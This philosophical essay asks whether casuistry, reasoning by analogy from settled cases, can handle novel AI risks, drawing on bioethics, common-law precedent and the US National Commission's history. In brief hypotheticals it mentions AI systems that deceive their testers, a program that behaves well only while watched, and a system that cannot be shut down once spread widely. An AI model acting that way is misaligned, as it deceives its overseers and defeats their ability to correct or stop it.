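# Can reasoning by analogy to settled cases handle genuinely novel AI risks?

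## How reasoning from settled cases works

Casuistry is moral reasoning that decides a new case by comparing it with settled ones and gives general principles a secondary role. A settled case, which casuists call a paradigm case, is one where people widely agree on the moral or legal answer. Someone unsure whether to read a dead parent's diary might start from a case nobody disputes, such as opening a stranger's sealed letter, and ask how the diary differs. Most people reason like this some of the time. Common-law judges do it as part of their job, and bioethicists adopted it as an explicit method in the 1980s.

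Lawyers, policy researchers and AI developers now reason about artificial intelligence by comparing an AI system to, for example, an employee or a defective product, and applying what they already believe about employees or products. But some AI systems deceive the people who test them, or carry out long series of actions without a person approving each one. There may be no settled case close enough to these systems to show what people should do about them.

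*The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), by the bioethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, gives the standard modern account of casuistry. Jonsen (1995) repeats its definition in *Casuistry*, an encyclopedia entry. Casuists reason by analogy from paradigms to an expert opinion about whether someone has a particular obligation and how strict it is. They frame that opinion in rules that are "general but not universal or invariable", because the rules hold with certainty only in typical conditions. The definition therefore includes a limit that matters for very new cases, whose conditions may not be typical.

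### Jonsen's three steps

A case from Plato's *Republic* is simple enough to take through the whole method. Socrates imagines a man whose friend left weapons with him while sane and asks for them back after losing his mind. In the passage, which Lee reproduces in *Dilemma from Plato's Republic, Book I*, Socrates assumes that nobody would think the man should return them. He uses the example to argue against defining justice as telling the truth and paying one's debts. A casuist would instead reason from the example to other cases. According to a note on the passage in the Perseids online edition, Plato's view that no act is good or bad in itself "opens the door to casuistry".

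Anna borrows a hunting rifle from her friend Tom and promises to return it whenever he asks. One night he comes to her door, shaking and convinced that his neighbours are plotting against him, and asks for the rifle.

In 1991 Jonsen named three parts of the casuist's work: morphology, taxonomy and kinetics. *Casuistry* (Tallmon 2001), an entry in an encyclopedia of rhetoric, explains each of them. Morphology means working out the structure of the case. Jonsen pictures a case as circumstances surrounding a centre of maxims, which are short rule-like sayings such as "do no harm". In a hard case the maxims conflict. Anna's circumstances include the promise, the hour, the rifle, Tom's state of mind and the people asleep next door. Her maxims are "return what you borrow" and "do not arm someone who is likely to hurt people". *Ethical issues in epidemiologic research and public health practice*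 (Coughlin 2006) describes the casuist as deciding which maxim should govern the case, and notes that different facts might call for a different maxim.

The casuist works through a fixed list of headings, which Jonsen calls topics, to avoid overlooking a circumstance. For clinical medicine, he and two colleagues proposed four topics: medical indications, the patient's preferences, quality of life, and context, such as costs. Each topic leads to further questions; under preferences, for example, a doctor asks what the patient wants, then whether the patient understands the choice and whether anyone is applying pressure. A list for borrowed property would presumably cover what the two people agreed, the owner's condition, and who else the loan affects.

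Taxonomy means placing the case in a line of similar cases that runs from clear to doubtful. At the clear end, Tom announces that he is going next door to shoot someone, and Anna keeps the rifle. Her actual case comes next, in which Tom threatens nobody but believes in a plot. Further along, he is merely drunk. Further still, he is sober but has been low since his divorce and will not say what he wants the rifle for. Here people start to disagree, and some would hand over a grown man's property while others would stall. In a second settled case, Tom is calm and wants his ladder back on Saturday. The more a case resembles that one, the stronger the duty to return the item.

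Jonsen's own examples also start with a clear case and move to harder ones. On killing, the casuists began with a vicious, unprovoked attack, where the prohibition plainly holds, and moved towards self-defence, where they allowed an exception. On withdrawing life support, Jonsen begins with a patient whose brain has died, since nobody has a duty to treat a dead body. He then considers patients in a persistent vegetative state, followed by patients with diminished mental capacity. People agree less as the cases get further from the first one.

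Kinetics is the movement of judgment along that line. Jonsen compares the settled case to a moving billiard ball that strikes a stationary one, passing on some of its certainty. How much it passes on depends on the circumstances, which we can test by changing them. If Tom comes back three weeks later, treated and calm, with a doctor who vouches for him, Anna no longer has her reason for refusing and again has a duty to return the rifle. If he is shaking because an armed burglar really is in his house with his children, and the police are an hour away, the judgment may change again. If the only difference is that the rifle is expensive or that Tom asks politely, the judgment stays the same.

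These variations identify the relevant similarities, which are the shared features that are part of the reason for the settled case's answer. Socrates' friend and Tom are both men who own weapons and are out of their minds, but only the weapons and the madness affect the answer. The method depends on telling relevant features from irrelevant ones.

A puzzling exception can also become a standard of comparison once people have argued it through. *Casuistry as bioethical method* (Braunack-Mayer, 2001) lists some modern cases that Jonsen treats as paradigms, including that of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman whose father went to court in 1975 for authority to take her off a ventilator.

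The practice is less orderly than the three steps suggest. The old casuists left almost no description of how they worked, so Jonsen had to infer a method from their verdicts, and he doubted whether "methodology" was the right word for it. Braunack-Mayer points out that Jonsen's steps vary from paper to paper. Sometimes he begins by finding the paradigm and sometimes by finding the topic. Following the steps also doesn't settle the case. Jonsen holds that someone with experience and good sense still has to see what is best in the circumstances, an ability he calls *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom.

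### The rise, fall and revival of casuistry

Casuistry developed around the practice of confession. Priests had to decide how grave a sin was and what excused it, and from the eighth century their teachers wrote them catalogues of typical cases, such as killing out of vengeance, in fear or in ignorance. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council required every believer to confess at least once a year, and demand for these books grew. In a second entry, titled *Casuistry*, Stone dates the golden era to 1450–1660. According to Jonsen, the decisive book was a handbook for confessors that the Spanish canon lawyer Martín Azpilcueta published in 1556. He dropped the alphabetical order of earlier manuals, grouped sins under the Ten Commandments, and worked through each group from the obvious cases to the complex ones. The Jesuits adopted his approach and extended it to trade, war and diplomacy.

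The Jesuits also defended probabilism, which badly damaged the method's reputation. Under this doctrine a person may act on any opinion backed by good arguments and respected authors, even when the opposite opinion has better ones. Critics replied that a clever casuist could then find a respectable argument for whatever his patron wanted to do. Blaise Pascal made that charge famous in his *Provincial Letters* of 1656–57, and by the end of the century most European thinkers had lost respect for casuistry. Two centuries later Henry Sidgwick, who held a Cambridge chair in "casuistical divinity", had the chair renamed "moral philosophy".

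Jonsen and Toulmin revived the method in their 1988 book, partly because they had seen members of a US commission on research ethics in the 1970s agree about cases while disagreeing about principles. Jonsen thinks Pascal took cases out of context and refuted only lax casuistry. But Jonsen is an advocate of the method, and Stone calls his and Toulmin's account of the tradition controversial, chiefly because they leave out probabilism and concede too much to Pascal. The dispute affects how far to trust the method now, because modern casuists can avoid laxity if it was peculiar to the seventeenth century, but face the same problem if it comes from the freedom to choose one's comparison.

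### Principles and precedents

The main rival to casuistry in bioethics is principlism, which starts from a few general principles and weighs them in each case. Its best-known version, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, has four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (not doing harm) and justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics*, none of the four is absolute or ranked above the others in advance. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, Beauchamp recalls that principles framed the field through the 1970s and early 1980s, and that casuistry was among the alternatives proposed after the mid-1980s.

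A principlist in Anna's hallway would weigh Tom's autonomy against the harm he might do, find the harm weightier, and keep the rifle. A casuist would keep it too, but would justify the decision differently. The principlist uses the principles to justify the judgment about the case. The casuist is surer that Tom should not have the rifle tonight than of any general ranking of autonomy and harm, and thinks people learned what "do no harm" means from cases like his. The two approaches still overlap. Jonsen denies that casuists reject principles; he thinks a principle settles some cases outright and needs exceptions in others. Coughlin, writing about Beauchamp and Childress's principles, says that people must make them more specific before applying them to practical problems, and that when two conflict someone has to choose between them or give one more weight.

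The difference matters most when no settled case applies. A principlist can still use the four considerations, though they are vague, while a casuist has only maxims, which hold reliably in the typical conditions people drew them from.

Common-law precedent is the method most similar to casuistry, and lawyers have described how it works more exactly. A precedent is a court's decision on a disputed point of law. Later courts must follow it when the facts are the same in the respects that matter, even if they think the earlier court got the law wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* contrasts this with private life, where a person who comes to doubt an old decision can reconsider it.

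Judges have two ways out of a precedent, and casuists have counterparts to both. Distinguishing means showing that a settled case does not govern a new one because they differ in a feature that matters. The encyclopedia's example concerns a trustee, someone who holds property for another person's benefit, who wrongly gives some of it away. A court rules that anyone who (A) receives trust property (B) in breach of trust and (C) without paying must give it back. In a later case A, B and C are all present, but the recipient has also (D) relied on the gift to her cost, for instance by pledging it as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep the property. It has two constraints. It must keep A, B and C in its new ruling and add to them, and the new ruling must still fit the result of the old case. It does fit, because D was absent there:

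- earlier ruling: A, B and C, so the recipient returns the property;
- later ruling: A, B, C and D, so the recipient keeps it.

Distinguishing therefore narrows a ruling without overturning the earlier result. Anna does the same when she refuses Tom the rifle but still thinks he should get his ladder back.

Overruling means giving up the accepted answer to a settled case. In law, only some courts can do this, and they generally need more than a belief that the earlier decision was wrong; a court may have to find it plainly wrong. People also overrule settled moral judgments. Before the Civil War, many Americans treated returning an escaped slave as an ordinary return of property to its owner. People later came to see that this answer had been wrong from the start. They did not correct it by finding a special feature that set escaped slaves apart from other property.

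Casuists have no court of appeal to announce such a change. A paradigm has authority because, in Jonsen's words, "the circumstances were clear, the relevant maxim unambiguous and the rebuttals weak" to almost any observer. He adds that the classical casuists checked one another's work by reading and criticising each other's books, which Braunack-Mayer describes as a form of continuous self-correction. But if a whole community shares a mistake, an outsider may have to point it out.

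### How new is a new case?

Cases can be new in different degrees, and the method has much better prospects with some than with others.

The mildest degree of novelty is a new instance of a known kind. If Tom had lent Anna a crossbow instead of a rifle, she might never have heard of anyone in her position, but she would have nothing new to work out, because the two weapons differ only in features that don't affect the answer.

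A case is harder when it combines known features in a new way. Tom is drunk and wants his car keys back. His daughter needs to get to a hospital, and no ambulance can take her there in time. Anna knows what to do about drunk drivers and about sick children, but she has no settled case that involves both. Those she has support opposite answers, so she must judge which feature counts for more.

A case is genuinely novel when the answer depends on a feature that no settled case contains, or contains only at a very different scale. In every variation on Tom's rifle, the rifle does nothing until someone picks it up. Suppose Tom had instead lent Anna an autonomous system, a program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one, and she discovered that it behaved well only while she watched. Whether she should return it, switch it off or warn somebody depends on what it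 will do by itself, and cases about borrowed tools don't help her judge that.

A case that looks strange can turn out to be an old one once somebody searches more widely for comparisons. People have always lent each other dogs and horses, which also act by themselves, and idle farmhands have always looked busy when the farmer walked past. But a borrowed dog may be a fair guide to a program that runs once, on one computer, and a poor guide to the same program when ten thousand copies run at the same time. A person would need to know whether that change of scale alters the answer, and they can't learn that from the comparison with the dog.

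What a settled case covers also depends on how people describe it. The encyclopedia's entry on precedent describes a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail inside. The court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. A later judge might take the ruling to cover drinks, things people consume, articles for human use, or anything that can injure someone if its maker is careless. A faulty heater is a new kind of case on the narrowest reading, but the same kind as the ginger beer on the widest. So two people can agree completely about a settled case and still disagree about whether the next one is novel.

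### Four tests

Anyone who decides a new case by a settled one relies on four things, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

1. Someone can find a settled case that shares the features on which the answer depends. A loose resemblance is not enough, since almost anything resembles something.
2. Competent people agree on it, both on its answer and on its being the right comparison. If one expert reaches for the borrowed dog and another for the faulty heater, the method has handed the decision back to whoever picks the comparison.
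3. Its answer is right for the new case. Agreement does not guarantee this, as the escaped slaves show.
4. People notice errors and correct them, by distinguishing the settled case or by overruling it.

Rightness is the hardest of these to check, because moral questions have no answer key. When a question is partly factual, such as whether a machine will behave as a comparison suggests, people can check that part by observing the machine. For purely moral questions, the best available evidence is probably a judgment that has survived long argument among people with different interests in the outcome.

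Correcting a mistaken judgment takes time as well as honesty. If Anna misjudges Tom, she may know by morning. A common-law court has to wait until someone brings a similar dispute, and opinion about escaped slaves took generations to change. In each of these examples, people can correct in a later case what they got wrong in the first, but they may not get that chance with a new technology that can do great and irreversible harm the first time it fails.

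## What an analogy can justify: the philosophical argument

Anna kept Tom's rifle because his case resembled one that nobody disputes, that of the man in Plato who wants his weapons back after losing his mind. Written out, her reasoning has four steps:

1. In the settled case the right answer is V (keep the weapons), and it is V because of features F (these are weapons, and their owner is out of his mind).
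2. The new case has F.
3. No further difference between the two cases defeats V.
4. So the right answer in the new case is V.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps. Hardly anybody doubts the answer about Plato's man. But Anna can't check step 2 without knowing what F is, which requires a view about which facts produced that answer. If the madness alone produced it, Tom shouldn't get his ladder back tonight either. For step 3, she needs a view about which differences could change the answer. Step 3 also covers differences she hasn't noticed, so she can't confirm it by working through a list of differences.

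### Where the sense of relevance comes from

The philosopher John Arras raised this problem in 1991 in probably the best-known critique of the revived method, which he later reworked as a chapter of *Methods in bioethics* (2017). One of his examples is infants with anencephaly, who are born without most of their brain and usually die within days. In the 1980s some doctors proposed using their hearts to save children with fatal heart defects. Supporters compared the infants to brain-dead patients, from whom surgeons already took organs. Opponents compared them to fetuses too undeveloped to survive, and a US commission had already rejected research that would shorten the life of such a fetus.

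Both sides could accept both settled cases, but they disagreed about which one the infant resembled in the way that counts. Arras argues that to choose, a casuist needs views about what death is, who counts as a person, and how far a good result can justify using someone. He calls these views "principles of relevance" and expects them to be full of theory once casuists state them. In *Theory and Bioethics*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also questions what guides casuists' reasoning.

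Jonsen answers that principles show which facts matter, and that a paradigm is the case where a principle applies most clearly. This is reasonable, but it makes casuistry much less distinct from principlism. Toulmin, by contrast, held that principles only summarise verdicts people have already reached. A casuist who agrees with him has to find the relevant features in the cases themselves, by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the judgment changes. This works for facts that people have some experience of judging, but nobody can test a feature they have never met or thought of.

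The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that a feature must count in the same direction in every case. A lie usually counts against an action, but he thinks it sometimes counts in favour, as when someone lies to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. If he is right, even a perfect match on F proves little, because F might support V in the old case and oppose it in the new one. More moderate philosophers reply that features such as lying keep their usual force under standard conditions, and that people need such generalisations to give each other reasons at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with them, which is plausible for most decisions on a hospital ward. But anyone who relies on this reply in a very new case must show that conditions there are standard, which comes close to assuming that the case isn't new.

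Even the description of a new case can decide in advance which settled case it is compared to. Arras, in *Principles and Particularity* (1994), points out that new medical technology often leaves people without agreed words for what they are doing. Doctors who stop feeding a patient through a tube could be described as killing her or as withdrawing a treatment that no longer helps, and each description more or less picks a different settled case. Settled cases also influence how people describe new ones. Miller, in *Narrative and Casuistry*, says a settled case works as "a kind of gestalt for viewing a moral case". A doctor who is already thinking of a settled case of killing will notice the features that make the new case resemble it.

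Comparison can still be useful. Suppose the director of a nursing home wants to study why patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat, and the patients can't give informed consent. The settled case is the Nazi experiments in which doctors exposed prisoners to lethal cold, also without consent. Arras compares the other circumstances. The prisoners were held in a death camp and exposed to deadly cold with no oversight, while the patients live in a regulated home and would be filmed at meals, with oversight by an ethics committee and the family's agreement. He concludes that these differences might justify the study. Most people would probably agree, because they already believe that danger and oversight matter as well as consent. But someone who thinks it is always wrong to use a person without consent could accept all these differences and still reject the study.

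### Bias, pluralism and overselling

In 1994, Loretta Kopelman treated the same gap as a problem of bias. A casuist has to describe and frame a case, select settled cases and compare them, relying at each stage on general views about what is relevant. Some of those views are unwarranted, while others are defensible but only one perspective among several. Kopelman argued that if people can't settle a dispute about relevance without general views, then reasoning from cases is no more basic than other kinds of moral reasoning.

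Her point about description applies in hospitals, where the account of a case often comes from the doctor in charge and leaves out what the nurses and social workers saw. Hofmann (2023), in *Biases in bioethics*, describes dozens of biases, including the anchoring effect (giving too much weight to the first information received) and the focusing illusion (fixing on some details and ignoring others). A casuist who starts from one vivid settled case seems prone to both. Hofmann took many of these biases from psychology and gave an example or two of each, so the review gives reasons to suspect that bioethicists have them but doesn't measure how often.

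Kevin Wildes, a Jesuit philosopher, made a more historical objection in 1993. Jonsen and Toulmin had borrowed their method from Catholic confessors, who shared a ranking of values and belonged to a church with the authority to interpret it. Modern societies have neither, so Wildes thought the method would not work there. Wildes (2018), in *Bioethics and Reason in a Secular Society*, still holds that secular bioethics has minimal content and often falls back on procedure, while religious communities have richer content. *Bioethics Reconsidered* (1996) likewise questions whether people share as full a morality as many bioethicists assume. Beresford (1996), in *Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?*, points to the lack of agreement on the goods at stake. Practical wisdom includes a grasp of those goods, so people who disagree about them can study the same case closely and still reach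 different conclusions.

The political theorist Michael Walzer, for example, concluded from the public health care programmes the United States had already created that Americans were committed to care according to need. Arras notes that one could as easily read those programmes as grudging exceptions to a free market. Both readings fit the same past decisions, so we can't use those decisions to choose between them.

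Tomlinson (1994), in *Casuistry in medical ethics*, argues that casuistry delivers much less than its advocates suppose and shares some weaknesses of the principle-based methods it was supposed to replace. The shared weaknesses, however, are not a reason to go back to principles.

### Strong's defence

In 1999 the bioethicist Carson Strong sorted the criticisms into five objections:

1. Casuistry requires a uniformity of views that a pluralistic society lacks.
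2. It can't produce consensus on controversial issues.
3. It can't critically examine people's intuitions about cases.
4. It gives different conclusions when people choose different paradigms.
5. It can't state the grounds of its conclusions.

Strong distinguished two versions of the method. Jonsen compares the new case with a single paradigm and a line of related cases. Strong, drawing on his experience in clinical ethics, compares the new case with two or more paradigms. He held that four of the five objections fail against Jonsen's version and that all five fail against his own.

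He seems clearly right about the fifth. Suppose a casuist overrides two parents because their child will die without a treatment that works and causes little pain. The casuist has stated the grounds plainly. Those grounds look like a small principle, which a casuist of Toulmin's kind would not want to admit, but Strong can easily accept this.

The objections about uniformity and consensus are weaker than they look, because the rival methods do no better. Philosophers haven't agreed on a theory of justice either. People with different theories sometimes agree about a case. Arras's example is a New York State task force on surrogate motherhood, whose members could all accept that the contracts amounted to selling babies. An argument can also be sound when some people reject it, so a lack of consensus doesn't by itself show that an analogy justifies nothing. But these points only defend analogy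 against other methods, and a hospital that has to act on a contested case still has no answer.

On the third objection, Strong claims too much. Arras worries that casuists only refine their prejudices, because they reason from verdicts that unjust practices may have shaped. The best counterexample is Justice Harry Blackmun's dissent in 1986, when the US Supreme Court upheld a state's ban on homosexual acts. Blackmun reasoned from earlier decisions on contraception, abortion and the use of pornography at home, and the Court reached his conclusion seventeen years later. So a reasoner can use some settled cases to challenge a prejudice. But Blackmun had settled cases that supported his conclusion, and he also relied on a general principle of individual liberty. Comparing the available cases won't reveal a mistake that they all share.

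### Two settled cases or one

Strong's version seems designed to meet the fourth objection, and cases of parents who refuse treatment for a child are a good test. Strong cites two American rulings. In the Labrenz case of 1952, Jehovah's Witnesses in Illinois refused blood transfusions for their newborn daughter, who had a blood disorder. Doctors testified that she would almost certainly die or suffer brain damage without transfusions, and that the procedure carried little risk. The court upheld an order to treat her. In the Hamilton case of 1983, a Tennessee minister refused treatment on religious grounds for his twelve-year-old daughter Pamela, who had Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer.

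Suppose a casuist had to decide Pamela's case with Labrenz already settled. A casuist who starts from Labrenz will incline towards treatment, since in both cases a child will die because of her parents' religion. But another clear case supports refusal. Imagine a child whose cancer has returned after every standard treatment, and whose parents decline an experimental drug that might add a few weeks. Hardly anyone would ask a court to overrule them. A casuist who starts from that case will notice that Pamela's treatment is harsh and may well fail.

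| | Labrenz | Pamela Hamilton | Child with returning cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without treatment | Almost certain death or brain damage | Death within months | Death within weeks |
| With treatment | Probable recovery | At best about an even chance of long remission | Perhaps a few more weeks |
| Burden of treatment | Slight | Heavy: chemotherapy and radiation | Heavy |

When both cases are considered, nobody can decide the argument by choosing which one to start from. Pamela's case is close to Labrenz in what she would lose if treatment were refused, close to the other child's in the burden of treatment, and between the two in the chance of success. The casuist has to explain why a fair chance of years of life outweighs months of harsh treatment. The Tennessee court ordered treatment, and a casuist could defend that decision by comparing Pamela's case with both of the others, without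 claiming that Labrenz had settled it.

Clinicians do something similar. Arras describes an intensive care unit where the parents of a baby, Robert Johnson, wanted everything done for him, though he had severe brain and lung damage and no prospect of recovery. The staff compared him with ordinary cases, in which parents decide, and with an earlier child on the same unit who had a fatal chromosome disorder. That child's parents had called surgery God's will, but the staff had refused to operate because surgery would cause great pain for no benefit. The staff judged Robert's case closer to the earlier child's. The comparison was two-sided, as Strong recommends, but one of its two standards was the unit's own earlier decision.

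Strong's version is therefore an improvement, but it doesn't fully answer the fourth objection. Somebody still chooses the two settled cases and the rows of the table, and the table doesn't supply the weights. *Whose harm?* shows that the problem extends to whether a case is settled at all. It examines the rule that the state may override parents whose refusal puts a child at serious risk of harm, which its defenders think applies most easily to Jehovah's Witnesses. A community of Jehovah's Witnesses could use the same rule to stop parents from *allowing* a transfusion, if its members believed that the blood would do the child a graver harm than death. So even Labrenz is settled only among people who share certain beliefs about what happens when someone dies.

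The table can also lack a row for a feature that matters. Dennis Lindberg, a boy in Washington State, had leukaemia and about a 70 percent chance of cure with chemotherapy and transfusions, according to *When Parents and Providers Disagree*. His odds were better than Pamela's, so the table places his case closer to Labrenz than hers. But Dennis himself refused blood because he was a Jehovah's Witness, and the aunt who was his guardian supported him. A judge declared him mature enough to decide, and he died a few days later. The ruling depended on his having convictions of his own, which the Labrenz baby could not have had.

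### Paulo's common-law model

In 2015, Norbert Paulo, a philosopher who works on law and ethics, addressed the criticisms that casuists are too conservative and that nobody can tell how they get from one case to the next. He replied to the first that casuists should generally stay faithful to their paradigms but, like judges, can distinguish or overrule them. That answers the charge that casuists can never change their minds, but it doesn't show when they should do so.

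He answers the second with an explicit model of analogical reasoning. He draws partly on the legal theorist Scott Brewer's three-stage account, which the refusal cases can illustrate. A reasoner first looks for a rule that would explain the settled answer, such as "a court may override a refusal that will probably kill the child when treatment will probably work". The reasoner then tests the rule against other cases and against the reasons for having it, and revises it where it fails. Anyone who accepts the ruling on Dennis Lindberg, for instance, will add "unless the child is mature enough to decide". Finally, the reasoner applies the rule to the new case by ordinary deduction.

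This is the most useful repair yet offered to the four-step argument. It puts F into words, so other people can challenge it before anyone acts on it. It also explains why a casuist would still want the cases after extracting a rule from them. The cases are the evidence for the rule, and people are often surer of them than of the rule. But the second stage depends on which cases are available for testing. A reasoner who knew only Labrenz and Hamilton could have tested the rule conscientiously and still left out the clause about maturity.

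### How an analogy breaks on a new case

The argument is more likely to fail for a genuinely novel risk than for any hospital dispute. The new case may lack a feature that the settled case suggests, which makes step 2 false, or its outcome may depend on a feature that the settled case lacks, which makes step 3 false.

Both happened when American courts first had to decide who owned oil and gas. In the nineteenth century some judges compared these substances to wild animals, which also cross property lines and belong to whoever catches them. A landowner could therefore keep whatever came up his well, even if it had flowed from under his neighbour's field. But wild animals breed, so hunters who leave some can come back to more, whereas oil does not replace itself on any timescale that matters to its owners. Oil also has a feature that game lacks, an underground pressure that pushes it up and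 is shared by all the wells in a field. Each new well reduces that pressure for the others. Neighbours raced to drill, the pressure fell, and a great deal of oil stayed in the ground until states began to limit drilling and output.

The judge and legal theorist Richard Posner, whose criticism Arras reports, says that judges facing this question should have talked to petroleum engineers and economists instead of reading cases about rabbits. That seems right, though the engineers could only have shown them which facts a fair rule had to deal with, not how to divide the oil fairly.

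Of the two failures, wrongly suggesting a feature is easier to catch than missing a decisive one. To catch the first, a careful person can write down F and check each item. Suppose a program lies to a customer and the company gives it a warning, as it would an employee. Warnings work on employees because they remember them and want to keep their jobs. If the program keeps no memory from one task to the next and has no stake in staying employed, the comparison fails, and anyone who knows how the program works can see why. No such checklist exists for a decisive feature that the settled case lacks. Nothing in the law of rabbits would lead a judge to ask about underground pressure. The judge would have to learn about it by reasoning from mechanism, which means predicting what a thing will do from how it works.

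Sometimes the missing feature is scale. In 1996 a federal appeals court found a right to a doctor's help in dying, partly by extending earlier decisions on contraception, abortion and the refusal of treatment. It set aside predictions that legalisation would lead to abuse, saying it was deciding "only the issue before us". The Supreme Court reversed the decision the following year. Arras takes no side on whether those fears were justified. He objects that comparing single cases leaves out the possibility that helping one patient to die is right but a law that covers everyone, including people with untreated depression, is a mistake. He sees a similar danger in small steps. If a public insurer already pays for dialysis, it seems arbitrary to refuse heart transplants, and then the next expensive machine. He fears a method that "graciously accommodates us" to any new technology, because each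 comparison may be sound even though nobody has asked how the whole series affects the rest of medicine.

Casuists have a way to register novelty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they ask whether a new case is more like one paradigm or another, and then whether the fit is close enough to give confidence. As the differences mount, confidence should fall, until the old principle no longer justifies anything and the casuist turns to another paradigm. In a very new case, everything depends on the second question, because some paradigm is always the nearest, however different it is. But casuists have no agreed measure of "close enough", and they can only count the differences they know about. People may also prefer not to look for differences. Hofmann's list of biases includes a reluctance to plan for a disaster that has never happened and a habit of expecting the future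 to resemble the present.

### Can new cases become settled in time?

Casuists reply that every settled case was once new. Karen Quinlan's was, and so was the case of the child with the chromosome disorder, whose treatment became a standard for the unit that later cared for Robert Johnson. In *Casuistry and computer ethics*, Coleman offers this old method as an answer to people who think computers raise unique problems and so need unique solutions, and argues that computer ethicists already reason this way. They may well do so, but that doesn't show whether their answers are right.

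The reply is a good one where it applies. A new case becomes settled when people decide it, see what follows, argue about it, and decide later cases in light of the argument. They can do this even when the first mistake is irreversible for the person who suffers it. If the judge was wrong about Dennis Lindberg, nobody can bring him back, but another court can treat the next boy differently. Doctors were able to learn a good deal in this terrible way because each error harmed one patient or a limited group, and there were later patients who could benefit from what they learned.

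When the first error could be catastrophic, people have to try to learn from smaller ones, such as trials, near misses and laboratory failures. But arguing from a small failure to a large one uses the same four steps, and the difference in size might make step 3 false. For example, a system that ten people can shut down in a laboratory might be impossible to shut down after it has spread to a million computers.

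In this kind of doubt, many of the old moralists required the safer course when a great deal was at stake, even if the riskier one had respectable arguments behind it. A modern casuist could adopt this rule, and it would protect people from an unrepeatable mistake better than any refinement in the choice of paradigms. But it is a general principle, and its force doesn't come from the resemblance between two cases. It also helps only someone who can tell which course is safer. With a new drug, it is often safer to wait. When several rivals are building a new technology at once, people who agree on the rule can still disagree about whether waiting is safer, and they will have to argue from what they know about the technology and the rivals.

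## What the record of bioethics shows: case histories

Jonsen and Toulmin came to believe in casuistry while working for a government commission, and their account of its meetings is still the best-known evidence that the method works. Other people who attended remember parts of the meetings differently.

### The National Commission

In 1972 newspapers reported that doctors of the US Public Health Service had spent forty years watching Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, go untreated for syphilis. Two years later Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Congress asked its eleven members for rules on research with fetuses, children, prisoners and people in mental institutions, and for the principles behind those rules. Gray (1995) recalls in *Bioethics Commissions* that the members ranged from Harvard's head of obstetrics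 to a law professor firmly opposed to abortion. Gray and Toulmin worked on the staff, and Jonsen was a member.

In Toulmin's 1981 description, which Benjamin (1995) quotes in *The Value of Consensus*, the members usually agreed even on quite detailed recommendations, but the Catholics gave Catholic reasons and the humanists gave humanist ones, and "they could not agree why they agreed about it". Jonsen wrote in 1986 that members often differed seriously over how to state a principle but quickly agreed about particular cases (quoted in Luna, *Reflexiones sobre los casos y la casuística en bioética*). According to Reichlin (2026), Jonsen also held that the members distilled the Belmont Report, their short statement of principles, from conclusions they had already reached. If these accounts are right, people can agree on which cases are acceptable without sharing a theory, which is what casuistry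 needs.

Jonsen's favourite example is the report on research with children, so it is a fair one to check. The new case was a study that offers no benefit to the child who takes part, carries more than minimal risk, and might help other sick children later. The members knew of many cases in which researchers had plainly wronged people who couldn't refuse, including Tuskegee, the Nazi experiments, and the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, where doctors had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells. They also knew of research with children that hardly anyone minded. In a 2004 interview for HHS, the US health department, Toulmin described a hearing at which a young lawyer denounced all research on young children. Members said afterwards that they would have to find a way of "decriminalizing Piaget", the psychologist who had studied children's thinking largely by talking to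 them and setting them puzzles. This one harmless case was enough to refute the lawyer's general rule, which makes it an excellent illustration of casuistry.

The hard case went much more slowly. Beauchamp (2006), in *Children and Clinical Research*, says it stalled the deliberations for about a year. Some people feared that strict limits would end research into children's diseases, others that scientists would exploit children who got nothing in return, and most members stood somewhere in between. In the end nine of the eleven accepted such studies on three conditions:

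- the risk is only a minor increase over minimal risk;
- the procedures are reasonably similar to ones the children have already experienced;
- the study is likely to yield important knowledge about the disorder in question.

The other two members filed dissents, and both attacked the reasoning. Robert Cooke, a physician, wrote that the Commission could appeal only to utility, meaning the overall balance of benefit. Robert Turtle, a lawyer, objected that the rule made sick children "doubly disadvantaged", since being sick would now expose them to extra risk. In his interview, Toulmin put the usual number of dissenters at perhaps two. So the famous consensus was a large majority, and on this question the members who rejected the reasoning also rejected the conclusion.

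The claim that members disagreed about principles also needs qualifying. Beauchamp, who wrote most of the Belmont Report, told HHS that they agreed completely on its three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. They argued about what these meant and how they related to each other, but not for long. He puts the recorded discussion of the report at under a hundred pages of transcript, and the chairman resisted reopening the list of principles. Toulmin thought the members were too easily satisfied with that list. These memories are compatible if the members agreed on three very broad principles and, mostly, on specific rules, but had no shared account of how to get from the principles to the rules. That is a weaker finding than the one in the textbooks.

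The members' agreement also has explanations other than a shared moral sense. They met every month for two days, with a dinner or social occasion on the Friday night, and Gray thinks the bonds they formed would be hard to match. He adds that they cared more about finding recommendations they could all accept than about arguing for them rigorously. Benjamin distinguishes consensus, where people reach the same conclusion by different routes, from compromise, where each side gives something up but keeps its own opinion. His example of compromise is the British committee that allowed research on human embryos for fourteen days after fertilisation and banned it afterwards. The phrase "a minor increase over minimal risk" seems to draw a similar line.

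Both sides could accept it without changing their minds. On a separate question, Beauchamp and Saghai (2012) found that the Commission thought oversight of ordinary medical practice needed improving but did not propose regulations, largely for prudential and political reasons.

It is also unclear how much the members reasoned from a settled case. Toulmin called Tuskegee a "backstop" against which they could compare harder questions, but his memory is shaky here, because he describes it as a series of cancer injections, apparently confusing it with the Brooklyn hospital. Jonsen, in his own interview for HHS, called Tuskegee "a constant echo". Beauchamp remembered it as a red flag that did little to help them decide about children or prisoners. Jonsen's best summary, in *The Birth of the Belmont Report* (1998), is that the commissioners believed as principlists and worked as casuists. That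 seems about right if "worked as casuists" means that they attended closely to circumstances, but there is little evidence that they moved step by step from a paradigm.

### What followed from the Commission's work

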